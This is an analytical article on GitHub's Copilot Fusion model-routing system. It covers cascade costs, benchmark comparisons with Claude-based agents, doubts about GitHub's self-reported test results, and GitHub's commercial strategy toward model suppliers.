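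A cascade saves money only if the check accepts the cheap attempt often enough. Suppose the cheap attempt costs 10 credits, the check 2 and the strong model 66, and the check accepts 60% of attempts. The average cost is 10 + 2 + 0.4 × 66, or about 38 credits, which is 42% less than always using the strong model. At these prices, the cascade is cheaper whenever the check accepts more than 18% of attempts. However, a check that accepts too many attempts would lower the bill while letting the 1900 error through.

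GitHub developed the rules for choosing a procedure by comparing many candidate policies on quality, cost and types of failure, rather than writing the rules by hand. It used beam search, which keeps the most promising candidates at each step and develops them further. HydraFusion leaves the code unchanged if the customer cancels a request or the result fails validation.

GitHub combined HydraFusion with Auto to make Copilot Fusion, and released it for general use on 28 October (GitHub, 2026). The customer now chooses only a level of effort: Standard for everyday work, High for harder tasks or Max for the most demanding. Administrators decide which models Fusion may use, and they can make it the default for the whole company. GitHub charges for every model that Fusion calls, so a draft with a critique costs more than the draft alone.

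Franzen (2026) interviewed Mario Rodriguez about the release for *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*. Rodriguez called Fusion "an orchestration engine at runtime" and said developers shouldn't have to think constantly about models. AT&T, a customer whose praise GitHub published, gave a more practical reason for automatic model choice. It said its developers often picked a powerful model for a hard task and forgot to switch back, and that Fusion Standard reduced this waste.

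Satya Nadella had expected an organising layer to do work that the February launch left to developers. Fusion automates some of that work, but it combines only the suppliers' models, without their harnesses.

### What the tests show

GitHub tested HydraFusion offline, on fixed sets of tasks rather than customers' live work. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the main baseline and ran every model at a medium level of reasoning. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI systems, later ran its own test of Copilot Fusion. In November, GitHub (2026) reported a result from a public leaderboard.

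| System and test | Who ran it | Baseline | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HydraFusion, TerminalBench 2.1 | GitHub, offline | Claude Opus 5 | 4.9 points higher | 67% lower (estimate) | Not given |
| HydraFusion, DeepSWE | GitHub, offline | Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 points lower | 36% lower (estimate) | Not given |
| HydraFusion, CheckpointBench | GitHub, offline | Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 points lower | 65% lower (estimate) | Not given |
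| Fusion Max, Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | 60, against about 62 | $5.59 a task, against $11.42 | About 40% less, according to GitHub |
| Fusion Max, Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Public leaderboard | Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | 71.2%, 5.4 points higher | 57% below Opus 5.5, 88% below Fable 5.2 | Not given |

The HydraFusion results are probably too favourable. GitHub refined the system repeatedly on the same three sets of tasks and then reported its best configuration on them. A system tuned this way usually does somewhat worse on tasks it hasn't seen. GitHub also recommended the preview mainly for large, well-described tasks that a developer could hand over in a single prompt, which leaves out much of the back-and-forth of ordinary programming.

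The test by Artificial Analysis is better evidence, because an outside firm ran it and used a different mix of tasks. Fusion Max cost 51% less than Claude Code and scored two points lower. It used about 7.2 million tokens a task, roughly half as many as Claude Code, so the saving didn't come only from cheaper models. GitHub claims that Fusion took 40% less time per task, but the firm didn't publish times.

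The index gives equal weight to three tests, and Fusion's results on them were uneven. It scored 71 on terminal tasks, 57 on answering questions about a repository, and 51 on FrontierCode, which tests changes to repositories. Claude Code scored 56 on FrontierCode. Fusion's lead on the public leaderboard and HydraFusion's only gain over Opus 5 also came from terminal tests. Fixing the calendar app is closer to FrontierCode, so terminal scores are a poor guide for a team that mostly assigns bugs.

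Cognition's Devin Fusion, which combines a Claude and a GPT model, scored 62 in the same index at $8.00 a task. It matched Claude Code's score at about 30% lower cost. Copilot Fusion was cheaper still but scored two points lower. Cognition, one of the companies GitHub invited to Agent HQ, now competes directly with GitHub in combining models.

Constantin reported a larger claim by Nadella, who wrote that Fusion delivers top-level quality 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost. The two numbers come from different tests, so a customer probably won't get both at once. The 40% is GitHub's figure for the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, where the cost was 51% lower. The 77% is the largest reduction in GitHub's own tests on DeepSWE, in which Fusion High and Max also beat comparable models by up to 8.7 points.

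Even at the lower price of $5.59, one task in the index costs 559 credits, more than half of a Pro subscriber's monthly allowance. The index's tasks are demanding and were run at the highest level of effort, so the leap-year fix should cost far less.

### More choice, or a way back to Copilot

Customers had more to choose from in December 2026 than in February. GitHub counts more than 20 models in Copilot, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and Microsoft's own MAI family. Customers can also connect open-source models or run models on their own computers. VS Code still has a menu of harnesses, and its new comparison feature can run several side by side. Fusion is optional, and administrators can exclude models from suppliers they distrust.

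Almost all of this new variety is in models, however. Customers can still choose only two outside agents, the same two as in February. GitHub has built most of its other new features, including agent apps, the Copilot app and Fusion, on Copilot's harness. The outside agents also don't always get the newest models. For example, GitHub's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 didn't include the Claude agent.

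LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s'insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026) came to a similar view after Universe. It described GitHub as adding its own agent features throughout software delivery, partly to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

GitHub also has a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement. Developers who pick the Claude agent may later decide to buy from Anthropic directly, whereas those who pick Fusion may not care which company's model wrote the code. GitHub can therefore replace an expensive model in Fusion with a cheaper one. On 17 November it added Microsoft's MAI-Code-2 to Fusion Standard, the level meant for everyday coding. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nothing from requests that go to Microsoft's model. Fusion gives GitHub the leverage over suppliers that Nadella had described to Dwarkesh Patel a year earlier.

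Some of the evidence has more innocent explanations. GitHub naturally develops its own harness fastest, because it can't rewrite Anthropic's. Automatic model choice also helps customers who now pay by the token and don't want to compare prices. And GitHub needs good models from its competitors for Fusion to work. In October, Fusion's pool included two Claude models and two from OpenAI.

Still, the past year fits better with the idea that GitHub is steering customers back to its own harness. If GitHub had mainly wanted to offer a choice of agents, it would have had good reason to finish the Claude and Codex previews, bring both to Copilot CLI and update customers on Jules and Devin. As far as its announcements show, it did none of these, but it gave Fusion a general release and a temporary 30% discount on model costs.

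Customers may not lose much by accepting this, since the choice of harness seems to make little difference to how many tasks a model solves. Those who prefer Anthropic's or OpenAI's harness can still assign an issue to Claude or Codex, but without Fusion's discount.
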